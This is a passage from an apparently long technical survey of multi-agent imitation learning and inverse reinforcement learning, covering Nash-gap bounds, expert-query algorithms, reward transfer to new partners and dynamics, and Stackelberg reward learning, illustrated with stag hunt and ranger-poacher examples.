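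Tang and colleagues prove the general point with a similar chain. Their two players share one reward, and the demonstrators follow a path with zero reward. One player can leave this path for a state where the demonstrators' reply would return play to the path. The learned partner replies differently there, so the deviating player can reach a path with a reward of 1 per step. The learner matches the demonstrators' state-action occupancy exactly, yet its regret is H − 2. Bergerault and colleagues adapt the example to games without a fixed end and get a gap of at least 1/(1 − γ) − 1, which is also 9 when γ = 0.9.

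The reverse implication does hold if the learner must have no more regret than the demonstrators under every possible reward. Suppose the reward is −1 for one joint action in one state and 0 otherwise. A player can always avoid the penalty by deviating, so its regret equals how often the penalty occurs. Tang and colleagues use this to show that such a learner must have the same occupancy measure as the demonstrators, and therefore the same values.

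### When the record includes every state

If the demonstrators visit every state, exactly matching their state-action distribution ρ is enough to produce an equilibrium. The policy in any visited state is π(a | s) = ρ(s, a)/μ(s), where μ is the state distribution, so two profiles with the same ρ behave identically in every state they visit. Bergerault and colleagues conclude that the learner recovers the demonstrators' equilibrium and has a Nash gap of zero.

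Matching how often the demonstrators visit each state is not enough to produce an equilibrium. The ordinary stag hunt has only one state, so every profile matches the demonstrators' state occupancy. One hunter on stag and one on hare would count as a perfect copy, although the stag hunter could gain 3 a day by switching to hare. Bergerault and colleagues show that the problem remains when play moves between states. In their three-state game, two players earn an average of 2/3 per step when they choose the same action and −1 when they choose different ones. Both patterns visit the three states equally often. If the learned players always choose different actions, either can switch and restore the demonstrators' behaviour, so the gap is at least (5/3)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this lower bound is 16.7, and the largest possible gap is 20.

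With approximate copies, how often the demonstrators visit each state also matters. Hunter 1 gets 3 a day from either choice at the camp, so it can cross the pass one time in 1,000 without breaking the equilibrium. The second valley then has an occupancy of 0.0009. If the machines hunt stag there and copy the demonstrators perfectly everywhere else, their cloning error is only 2 × 0.0009 = 0.0018, but their Nash gap is still almost 9.

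Tang and colleagues bound this effect using β, the lowest share of time that the demonstrators spend in any state, and u, a limit on how much a single wrong action can reduce the value when the demonstrators carry on from there, even if one player is deviating. u is small if the demonstrators can recover from mistakes and can be as large as H if they can't. With an imitation error of ε, the regret gap is at most on the order of εuH/β, both for cloning and for methods that practise in the environment. Practice stops errors from compounding in the value gap, but it doesn't show the learner how the demonstrators would have responded to a deviation.

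### Reweighting the record or asking the experts

Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms that remove β from the bound. MALICE works with a fixed record that includes every state:

1. For each player and each possible deviation, it runs the current policies with that deviation and notes which states they reach.
2. It gives each recorded state a weight, equal to how often the deviation reaches it divided by how often the demonstrators did.
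3. It updates the policies to reduce the weighted error under the worst deviation, then repeats the process.

A hunter who always crosses the pass spends 90% of the discounted time in the second valley, compared with 0.09% in the record. MALICE therefore gives the records from that valley a weight of 1,000, so the machines' error counts as 1.8 instead of 0.0018.

BLADES is for records that leave out some states. It also runs every deviation, then asks the experts what they would do in the states the deviations reach and trains on their answers. One visit to the second valley would be enough to learn that both hunters hunt hare there.

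Both algorithms have a regret gap of the order of εuH. For MALICE, however, ε is the weighted error, and the learner has few examples to help reduce it in rarely visited states. Tang and colleagues don't calculate how many demonstrations this takes. The loop over deviations is also a serious obstacle. Freihaut and colleagues point out that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of states, and a player with two actions in each of 30 states already has about a billion deterministic policies. Tang and colleagues describe the algorithms as idealised and leave practical versions to future work.

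### Players with no reason to go elsewhere

Unvisited states matter less if no player would want to go there. A dominant strategy is one that is a best response whatever the others do. If every demonstrator has one, player i can do no better against the learned partners than by using the demonstrator's own policy. The Nash gap is then

maxᵢ [ Vᵢ(πᵢᴱ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ].

Bergerault and colleagues add and subtract the demonstrators' value Vᵢ(πᴱ). Each of the two differences then compares the demonstrators with a profile that is close to them in the states they visit. This gives

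NashGap ≤ 2nε_BC/(1 − γ)².

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is dominant. Suppose two machines each defect with probability 0.9 and lose 1 whenever they cooperate. Each could gain an average of 0.1 per round by always defecting, so with γ = 0.9 the Nash gap is 1. The bound for the same payoffs is 160. To guarantee a gap of 1 with rewards between −1 and 1, each machine's probability of defecting would have to be within about 0.1 percentage points of the demonstrator's. The result shows that the gap vanishes as the copy improves, but it is of little use for judging the quality of a typical copy.

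The hunters have no dominant strategy. For such games, Bergerault and colleagues ask how far a player's best responses can move when its partners change slightly. They define a function δ(ε) that limits how much any best response can differ from the demonstrated policy, in the states the demonstrators visit, when the other players' policies differ from theirs by at most ε. With two players, the bound becomes

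NashGap ≤ (4ε_BC + δ(ε_BC))/(1 − γ)².

Their general formula replaces 4 with 2n and keeps δ(ε_BC). With more than two players, though, their definition requires the combined error of the other players, which can be up to (n − 1)ε_BC.

The function behaves very differently in three examples:

- **Joint stag hunt.** Stag remains the only best response as long as the partner hunts it more than three times in four. This means δ(ε) = 0 for any error below 0.5, and the bound is as good as with dominant strategies.
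- **Mixed equilibrium.** Each hunter is indifferent, so always hunting hare is already a best response. It differs from the demonstrated mixture by 1.5, however accurate the copy is.
- **The two valleys.** Machine 1's best response is to cross the pass even though machine 2 matches the record perfectly. The bound therefore can't reach zero.

The mixed equilibrium shows that the bound can be too pessimistic. If both machines hunt stag 76% of the time instead of 75%, either could gain only about 0.01 in a single hunt by changing its strategy. The bound is about 3.2, more than the largest gap possible in the game, because it depends on how much the best response changes, even when the player gains little from that change.

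Bergerault and colleagues argue that entropy regularization makes δ better behaved, because soft players adjust gradually when their partners change. They also construct games in which the demonstrators visit every state, but visit the decisive one so rarely that a tiny cloning error can reverse a player's best response. An imitation learner can't calculate δ from recorded play alone, because best responses depend on the rewards.

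Their hardness result concerns the best case, which is the smallest Nash gap that a profile could have in a one-shot, two-player game if its distance from an equilibrium is the matching error ε_ρ. Computing this number is PPAD-hard even when all the payoffs are known. The proof shows that an efficient way to compute it would reveal which actions an equilibrium uses, and a linear program would then give their probabilities. Testing a particular profile in a known game is still much easier, so the imitation error isn't a convenient substitute for that test.

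### How well the record covers deviations

The requirement that demonstrators visit every state is stronger than necessary, since some states may be of no use to a deviating player. Freihaut and colleagues replace it with a coefficient for two-player zero-sum games. Let μᴱ and νᴱ be the demonstrators' policies and μ̂ and ν̂ the learned ones. Let μ* be a best response to ν̂, let ν* be a best response to μ̂, and let d(s) be the discounted share of time spent in state s. The coefficient is

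C = max d(s; μ*, νᴱ)/d(s; μᴱ, νᴱ) + max d(s; μᴱ, ν*)/d(s; μᴱ, νᴱ),

where each maximum covers all states and best responses. It measures how much more often play would reach a state if one player switched to the deviation that best exploits the learned partner, while the other player kept following the demonstrators.

Demonstrators appear in this formula because of how the proof splits the gap. If V is player 1's value, the two players' possible gains add up to V(μ*, ν̂) − V(μ̂, ν*). Neither demonstrator can be exploited, so V(μ*, νᴱ) ≤ V(μᴱ, νᴱ) ≤ V(μᴱ, ν*), and the total gain is at most

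[V(μ*, ν̂) − V(μ*, νᴱ)] + [V(μᴱ, ν*) − V(μ̂, ν*)].

In each bracket, one player makes the same deviation against the copy of its partner and against the original partner. The learner therefore needs to imitate the partner well in the states that a deviating player reaches against the original.

With N recorded runs, S states and at most A actions per player, cloning achieves

NashGap ≤ C × 8/(1 − γ)² × √(SA log²(2S/p)/N)

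with probability at least 1 − p. The smallest possible C is 2, when deviations lead nowhere new. In the two valleys, which are not a zero-sum game, the same calculation gives about 1,001 if the hunters cross one time in 1,000. Since N grows with C², this multiplies the data required by about 250,000. If they never cross, C is infinite.

The bound's constants are too large for planning an experiment. With 72 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, p = 0.05 and the lowest possible C, the bound requires nearly 50 billion runs to guarantee a gap of 1. It is more useful for showing what the difficulty depends on.

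Freihaut and colleagues prove that an infinite coefficient can make the task impossible. For any method that uses only a fixed record, there is a zero-sum game in which its expected Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ), however much data it has and even if it knows all the transition probabilities. In the chain from Tang and colleagues, knowing these probabilities would help the learner choose actions in the unfamiliar state that lead back to the demonstrators' path. In the new game, every joint action in the critical state leads to a different state that the demonstrators never visited. One player's gain is also the other's loss, so the learned player is worse off, whereas crossing the pass would have benefited both hunters.

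### A finite coefficient is not enough

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* shows that cloning does not always work well when each demonstrator's policy is the only best response to the other's, contrary to what Freihaut and colleagues expected. The counterexample is a zero-sum game with three states. In the first state, player 2 chooses between going to the second, where both players get 0, and the third, where they play another game.

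Suppose that in the third state player 1 chooses between two doors. One gives player 1 a payoff of 0.1 and the other a payoff of -1, and player 2 gets the negative of player 1's payoff. A demonstrator who knows the doors would pick the good one, so player 2 never goes to the third state and the record doesn't show which door is good. Whatever rule a machine uses to choose, it loses an average of 0.45 over the two possibilities for which door is good, and player 2 can exploit this by going to the third state. If the players repeat the third state at every later step, the loss grows with the length of the game.

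The original example has a slightly uneven version of matching pennies in the third state. With those payoffs, a machine that chooses both actions equally often happens to be safe, so the doors are a clearer example.

Going to the third state would be a mistake against the real demonstrator, so a coefficient based on best responses to the demonstrators ignores it. The relevant measure is C_max, which covers best responses to every policy the learner might produce. The paper proves that any method using a fixed record may need on the order of C_max/ε² demonstrations to reach a gap of ε. Cloning needs at most about C_max²/ε², ignoring other factors, so no such method can improve on its 1/ε² rate. The paper also notes that C_max is difficult to calculate even for a small grid game, which makes it hard to check in advance whether cloning is safe.

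### Exploring with experts available

A learner that can query the experts doesn't depend on this coverage. The two algorithms from Freihaut and colleagues in the previous section differ in how they find states to query. MAIL-BRO obtains a best response to the current learned policy, plays the two against each other, and asks the expert for an action in a state they reach. MURMAIL trains an opponent to steer play toward states where the learner and the expert disagree most.

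MURMAIL measures disagreement by the squared difference between their action probabilities. The learner doesn't know the expert's probabilities, but it can estimate this quantity by asking for two independent actions, A and A′, in the same state:

1{A = A′} − 2π(A | s) + Σ π(a | s)².

The first term is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. If the expert always hunts stag and the learner does so 90% of the time, the result is 1 − 1.8 + 0.82 = 0.02, which equals 0.1² + 0.1².

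Both algorithms search for new deviations every time the learned policy changes, whereas MAIL-WARM, from *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, explores once, before learning. Like the later neural method from Viano and colleagues, it lets each player explore in turn against the other's expert, then clones the experts' replies. For every state and time step, it trains policies for the exploring player using an artificial reward for being in that state at that time. It then picks among these policies at random to collect the replies.

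This works because of the earlier split of the Nash gap. A copy of player 2 must be accurate in the states that a deviating player 1 reaches against the real player 2, and those are the states that player 1 explores. The algorithm may miss states that are very hard to reach, but these can't contribute much to the gap. The algorithm never needs the true rewards.

The number of expert queries is on the order of H⁷S³A³/ε², so halving the target gap requires four times as many queries, a much smaller increase than with MAIL-BRO or MURMAIL. The paper proves that no method can improve on this dependence on ε. The dependence on the other factors may be improvable, and doubling the length of the game multiplies the bound by 128.

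The methods were compared on a 3 × 3 grid where two players race to a goal and their joint positions give 72 states. Cloning levelled off at a substantial Nash gap. The gap was smaller when the data came from a mixture of several equilibria, which covered more states. Copying such a mixture is safe in a two-player zero-sum game. MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM kept reducing the gap as they made more queries, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than MURMAIL.

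### Learning from similar states

In these analyses, a learner can infer nothing about one state from what it sees in another. Viano and colleagues relax this in linear Markov games, where d known features describe each state and action. When the other players follow the experts, a player's expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. The features must also be rich enough to reproduce the experts' policies.

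A deviation then causes trouble only if its average features point in a direction that the record covers poorly. If the hunters' record includes a third valley that resembles the second, and the demonstrators hunt hare there, a learner can infer what they would do across the pass. The new coefficient is never larger than C_max and can be finite even when C_max is infinite. The coefficient would be smallest if every state had the same features, but those features couldn't describe most games.

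When the features don't provide enough coverage, the learner can again query experts. The algorithm replaces the separate search for each state with a bonus for trying unfamiliar combinations of features. Its query bound is on the order of H⁷d⁴/ε², omitting a factor for the scale of the game, and doesn't depend on the number of states. On the same grid, Viano and colleagues compared 288 features that treat every state separately with 80 that describe how states are related. The smaller set reduces d⁴ by a factor of about 168, and the algorithm converged faster with it.

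### Zero-sum and general-sum guarantees

These results don't all apply to the same games:

| Work | Main analysis | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | General-sum, correlated equilibrium | Nash equilibrium, if the learned policies are independent |
| Bergerault and colleagues | General-sum, any number of players | Games with a fixed number of steps |
| Freihaut and colleagues | Two-player zero-sum | An outline for general-sum games with more players |
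| *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* | Two-player zero-sum | MAIL-WARM for general-sum games with more players |
| Viano and colleagues | Two-player zero-sum | Proofs for general-sum games with more players |

The impossibility results for zero-sum games also rule out any method that works in all general-sum games, since these include the zero-sum ones, but positive results need a separate proof for general-sum games. MAIL-WARM can be extended to them without the number of queries growing exponentially with the number of players. A Nash equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by deviating alone, so the learner can let each player explore in turn while the others follow their experts.

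General-sum games also require more of the experts, because their answers must belong to the same equilibrium. Suppose the learner asks what to do in the second valley, and hunter 1's expert has the joint stag hunt in mind while hunter 2's has the joint hare hunt. Even if the learner copied both answers perfectly, one machine would hunt stag alone.

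## Do the inferred rewards still work when play changes?

One of the main reasons to infer rewards is that a copied policy is a fixed rule, which can fail as soon as the game changes. If two machines have copied hunters who take one path to the stags, and a landslide blocks that path, the machines will keep walking into the rubble. Machines that had inferred the hunters' rewards could use them to plan another route.

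Freihaut and Ramponi tested the idea on a 3 × 3 grid where two agents walk to their goals. They inferred rewards from equilibrium play on the original grid, using a largest-margin rule to choose among the feasible ones. They then reused these rewards on two altered grids, one where upward moves from certain squares failed half the time and one where an obstacle blocked the way. Behavioural cloning did better on the original grid when there were few samples, and it still worked reasonably well when moves were unreliable. But with the obstacle, one cloned agent never reached its goal, and the Nash gap reached its maximum. The inferred rewards carried over better, especially with more samples.

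### Solving the same game again

In other games, feasible rewards can fail even if nothing has changed. Freihaut and Ramponi use the matching game outlined earlier to prove that a learner can solve the game exactly under a feasible, non-constant reward and still have a Nash gap of order 1/(1 − γ) in the true game.

They label the game a stag hunt, but its payoffs are those of a battle of the sexes, so we can return to the two friends choosing between a concert and a match. If the friends meet at the concert, friend 1 gets 3 and friend 2 gets 2. If they meet at the match, friend 1 gets 2 and friend 2 gets 3. As before, only the first choice matters, and at each later step both friends get 1 if they met and 0 if they didn't.

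The observer sees both friends go to the concert. In one feasible explanation, friends who missed each other also get 1 at every later step, and friends who met at the match get −1. With suitable rewards for the first evening, these are the discounted totals for friend 1 and friend 2 when γ = 0.9:

| Friend 1, friend 2 | True game | Inferred game |
|---|---|---|
| Concert, concert | 12, 11 | 11, 11 |
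| Concert, match | 0, 0 | 8, 11 |
| Match, concert | 0, 0 | 11, 8 |
| Match, match | 11, 12 | −11, −11 |

Meeting at the concert is an equilibrium of the inferred game, because a friend who switched would still get 11. But going to different events is also an equilibrium. If friend 1 is at the concert and friend 2 is at the match, friend 2 gets 11 either way, and friend 1 would drop from 8 to −11 by switching. In the true game, both get nothing when they go to different events, and either could gain 11 by joining the other, or 12 if they had swapped events.

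A learner that picks one of the three pure equilibria at random therefore has an expected Nash gap of (0 + 11 + 12)/3 ≈ 7.7. With γ = 0.99, the expected gap rises to about 68, because the friends suffer the effects of one bad evening for longer.

The proposition covers any algorithm that returns a non-constant feasible reward, but its proof uses one particularly bad choice of reward. An algorithm that returned the true rewards, which are also feasible, would not fail in this way. The result shows that fitting the data isn't enough to prevent the failure, but it does not establish how often a sensible selection rule would fail.

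In an experiment on the same game, Freihaut and Ramponi inferred a feasible reward, computed its equilibria, picked one at random and measured its gap in the true game. Over 10,000 repetitions, they found new equilibria that players could exploit in the true game. They suggest designing an algorithm that looks for rewards under which the observed profile is the only equilibrium. This would prevent the failure, but for the hunters it would rule out the true payoffs, which have three equilibria. The observer would have to choose something like the game where stag is always better, and would then wrongly advise a hunter whose new partner hunts hare to hunt stag.

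### New partners

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how rewards fail with new partners. Their method replaces the multi-agent problem with one single-agent problem per player:

1. Estimate every player's policy from the record, for example by behavioural cloning.
2. For each player, hold the others to these policies and use a single-agent method to infer a reward.
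3. Return the rewards together.

This approach doesn't require solving the game for an equilibrium or assuming that it has only one. The guarantees depend on a property called utility matching, which requires any policy that is optimal under the inferred reward to earn within ε of what the demonstrator earns, whichever reward in the allowed class is the true one. When this property holds, the observed profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium under the inferred rewards.

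In a one-shot game with n players and a broad enough class of rewards, the learned profile is also a 2nε-Nash equilibrium under the true rewards if the demonstrators were in exact equilibrium. The proof doesn't extend to most Markov games, where players affect one another's transitions. Errors in the first step can increase the utility-matching error by as much as 2R_max nc/(1 − γ)², where c bounds the error in each player's estimated policy. With two players, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and c = 0.01, this increase can be as large as 4, while the maximum possible return is 10.

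Utility matching is a strong assumption. In the hunters' mixed equilibrium, a single-agent reward can explain the mixture only if stag and hare are worth the same. Always hunting hare is then also optimal, but if only stag were rewarded, that policy would get far less reward than the demonstrator. The single-agent method therefore also needs a way to reproduce the demonstrator's frequencies, such as the maximum entropy principle.

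Fu and colleagues tested the method on keep-away, the pursuit game from the MA-GAIL experiments, and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Players | Largest gain from deviating | Player 1's return | Player 2's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.011 | −3.84 | 0.045 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.032 | −3.87 | −0.030 |
| MA-GAIL | 0.033 | −3.94 | 0.155 |
| One problem per player | 0.067 | −6.50 | −0.122 |
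| Random | 41.3 | −37.5 | −4.13 |

They regard the three learning methods as roughly equivalent, although player 1 earned much less with their method. To find the gains, they trained each learned policy further on its true reward, so the figures are lower bounds on those gains. For this one game, they also provide the deviation test that Song and colleagues did not run in their experiments with MA-GAIL.

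Low regret in this test doesn't show that the rewards would work with new partners, because the players kept the partners they had trained with. In a one-shot game, each inferred reward depends only on the player's own action. The method recovers the player's payoffs against the observed partner and uses the same payoffs for every other partner.

The game of chicken shows how this can go wrong. Two drivers approach a junction, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 0. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −10.

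Fu and colleagues inferred rewards from an equilibrium where driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight. Driver 2's inferred reward was 0.267 for going straight and −0.233 for swerving, whatever driver 1 does. A driver who follows this reward would crash into another driver who goes straight and get −10, when swerving would have given −1.

They define player-agnostic rationality to rule out such rewards. It requires the best payoff available under the inferred reward to be within ε of the best under the true one, whatever strategies the other players use. Because the definition compares payoffs instead of actions, multiplying the true payoffs by ten would fail the test even though it wouldn't change anyone's behaviour. Swapping a hunter's payoffs for stag and hare would pass, because the better of 4q and 3 is the same either way, but the hunter would then choose the wrong prey. The definition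 allows such swaps, so the record of play has to rule them out.

They propose two remedies. One is to observe the same player with different partners, as in the earlier examples where a second partner revealed more of a hunter's payoffs. The other, which they pursue, is to restrict the possible rewards so that only one fits any given equilibrium. This is possible in auctions under mild assumptions because the main unknown is how much each bidder values the item.

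In a first-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If bidders' values are independent and spread evenly between $0 and $100, each of n bidders bids (n − 1)/n of its value in equilibrium. Someone who bids $40 against one rival must value the item at $80, and would bid $64 against four rivals. A cloned bidder would still bid $40 even then. In simulations of several types of auction, Fu and colleagues recovered bidders' values accurately, and the inferred rewards carried over to new settings. Their success depended on knowing the form of the payoffs, which the observer of the two hunters doesn't know.

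### What a leader needs to know

A player who wants to act well may not need the exact rewards of the others. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault and colleagues study a leader who commits to a policy μ and a follower who sees it and responds softly. The leader knows its own reward but not the follower's. If J(μ) is what the leader expects to earn once the follower has responded, the Stackelberg sub-optimality of μ is

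SubOpt(μ) = max J(μ*) − J(μ), where the maximum runs over all the leader's policies μ*.

Suppose hunter 1 leads and hunter 2 follows with λ = 4. If hunter 1 commits to stag, hunter 2 hunts stag 98% of the time and hunter 1 earns 3.93. If hunter 1 commits to hare, it earns 3. When both hunt hare, the Nash gap is 0, but hunter 1's policy has a Stackelberg sub-optimality of 0.93.

The goal is to infer the follower's reward well enough that the leader's best policy under the inferred reward is close to optimal under the true one. Bergerault and colleagues call this strategic identifiability. It allows errors in the inferred reward that don't affect what the leader should do.

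Unlimited data may not be enough even for this weaker goal. Suppose the observer watches the follower while hunter 1 hunts stag three mornings in four. The follower is then indifferent and chooses each prey half the time. As in the mixed equilibrium earlier, a follower with all its payoffs reversed in sign would behave in the same way. The first follower wants to match the leader and the second wants to differ, which matters a great deal for what the leader should do:

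| Leader's policy | Leader's payoff if the follower wants to match | Leader's payoff if the follower wants to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Always stag | 3.93 | 0.07 |
| Stag 53% of the time | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Always hare | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The first policy is best with the first follower, and the second is best with the other. A leader who guesses wrong loses 2.46 or 3.40, depending on the follower. Always hunting hare is safer, but it still gives up 0.93 or 0.47. More mornings under the old policy would not help the leader choose.

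Bergerault and colleagues prove the general result with a similar pair of games. For any policy the leader might use while learning, they construct two follower rewards that make the follower indifferent under that policy but respond in opposite ways when it changes. No method that uses only this policy can guarantee, with a probability above 1/2, a sub-optimality of at most

(1/(1 + exp(−λ)) − 1/2)/3.

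The leader's reward in these games is 0 or 1, so at λ = 4 the limit is about 0.16. The two games are chosen to suit the observed policy, so the result doesn't mean a single policy is always uninformative.

Changing the leader's policy removes the difficulty. If hunter 1 commits to stag for one morning, the first follower hunts stag with probability 0.98 and the second with probability 0.02, so observing that morning's choice is nearly enough to tell which follower it is.

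### Choosing informative policies

With more complicated rewards, it is less obvious which policies to try. The algorithm that Bergerault and colleagues propose assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that λ is known. It works as follows:

1. In a warm-up phase, try a range of policies chosen in advance, and fit the weights by maximum likelihood.
2. Find the policy whose response should be most informative about the weights that are still uncertain.
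3. Use that policy, record one response and fit the weights again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, then compute the leader's best policy under the final weights.

The algorithm measures information by how much the predicted response would change if the weights changed. In the two hunters example, responses to one leader policy reveal one combination of the follower's preferences when the leader hunts stag and when the leader hunts hare. After enough mornings with the same policy, the algorithm has a good estimate of that combination, so a different policy is more informative.

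Choosing policies well can't make learning arbitrarily fast. Bergerault and colleagues prove that for any method, there are games with at least 32 features where the expected sub-optimality after K observations is at least

(R_max/44) √(d/K), for K ≥ 4d,

where R_max is the size of the leader's largest reward. In the games behind this bound, the leader has d actions, and only one of them makes the follower more likely to do what the leader wants. The leader has to divide its K observations among them, so each action gets about K/d on average, which is too few to detect an effect much smaller than √(d/K).

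For their algorithm, they prove an upper bound that shrinks as d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on λ and the size of the weights. Both bounds imply that halving the loss takes about four times as many observations, but they differ by a factor of √d. The paper also states a bound on the average loss without this extra factor, but that bound doesn't follow from the high-probability one, which includes the factor at every confidence level.

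One simulation shows when choosing policies deliberately, rather than at random, matters most. The leader has one risky action and many safe ones. The safe actions always earn 0.75. The risky one earns 1 if the follower cooperates, which happens 88% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The leader can learn this only by trying the risky action, because the follower's responses to the safe ones contain no information. The algorithm quickly focused on the risky action. Methods that used random policies learned much more slowly and fell further behind as the number of safe actions grew.

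### Rangers and poachers

The main test is a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, built from recorded elephant movements. It represents the park as a 5 × 5 grid with 23 accessible squares. Rangers first choose probabilities for 23 patrol schedules, and poachers then choose a square in response. A poacher's reward is proportional to v(1 − 2c/3), where v is the value of the square and c is the share of it that the patrol covers. The algorithm is given the features v, c and cv, but not their weights.

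Bergerault and colleagues compared their active learning algorithm with methods that try random patrols and methods that learn from one fixed expert policy. They ran each method 50 times. The algorithm matched or beat all the others on the rangers' original objective. The method that came closest used maximum likelihood on responses to a patrol policy that was already optimal, which real rangers wouldn't have at the start.

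They then gave the rangers ten new objectives, each with different priorities for the squares, without collecting any more data. Active learning had a clearer advantage over the fixed-expert methods here. Responses to one patrol policy may be enough to improve that policy, but new priorities can send patrols to squares it rarely covered.

In this test, one patrol policy over 23 squares gives 22 log-odds equations for only three weights, so it can identify the weights unless the equations are degenerate. The results therefore concern how efficiently the methods learn, and the test isn't an example of the impossibility result.

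The theory also doesn't fully explain the algorithm's success. The warm-up the theory requires grows exponentially with λ and the size of the weights. For this park, it would be on the order of 100,000 observations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But the algorithm ran with either 50 warm-up observations or none, out of about 1,600, and the warm-up made little difference.

The elephant data are real, but the poachers are simulated and follow the assumed model exactly. Real poachers may not know the patrol probabilities, and if they realised the rangers were learning from their choices, they could choose squares to mislead the rangers. The guarantees also apply only to one-shot games. It is an open problem to extend them to games played over time, where the leader's policy determines which states the leader can learn about.

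### Different dynamics

Sometimes the players and their aims stay the same but the physical system changes, for example when a controller designed for one car is used in a slightly heavier one. Ren and Kamgarpour study this for the linear-quadratic games described earlier. They compare the policies derived from the inferred and true costs on the altered system. The difference in a player's total cost grows at most linearly with the errors in the dynamics and in the inferred cost parameters.

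For a single agent with known costs, earlier work found that a small error ε in the dynamics raises the cost by only about ε², because the cost is almost flat near the agent's minimum. In a game, a player's cost is at a minimum only with respect to its own policy. Suppose car 1's cost is (y₁ − r₁)² + y₂, and car 2 drives at its own preferred position r₂. If the inferred r₁ is wrong by 0.01, car 1's cost rises by 0.0001, but the same error in r₂ can raise it by 0.01.

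A linear bound is useful when the inferred parameters are close to the true ones. But several sets of parameters may fit the observed policies, so the chosen set can be far from the true one even with perfect data. The friends' game shows how much harm such an error can do, although the bound doesn't cover that game.

The bound also excludes shared constraints. To include them, Ren and Kamgarpour would need to know how the multipliers change with the data, but the multipliers may not be unique, as in the earlier example of the driver who may or may not have swerved by choice.

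Tests of the unconstrained case used a traffic simulation and real robots. The inferred costs worked on systems with similar enough dynamics, and performance fell roughly linearly as the errors grew.
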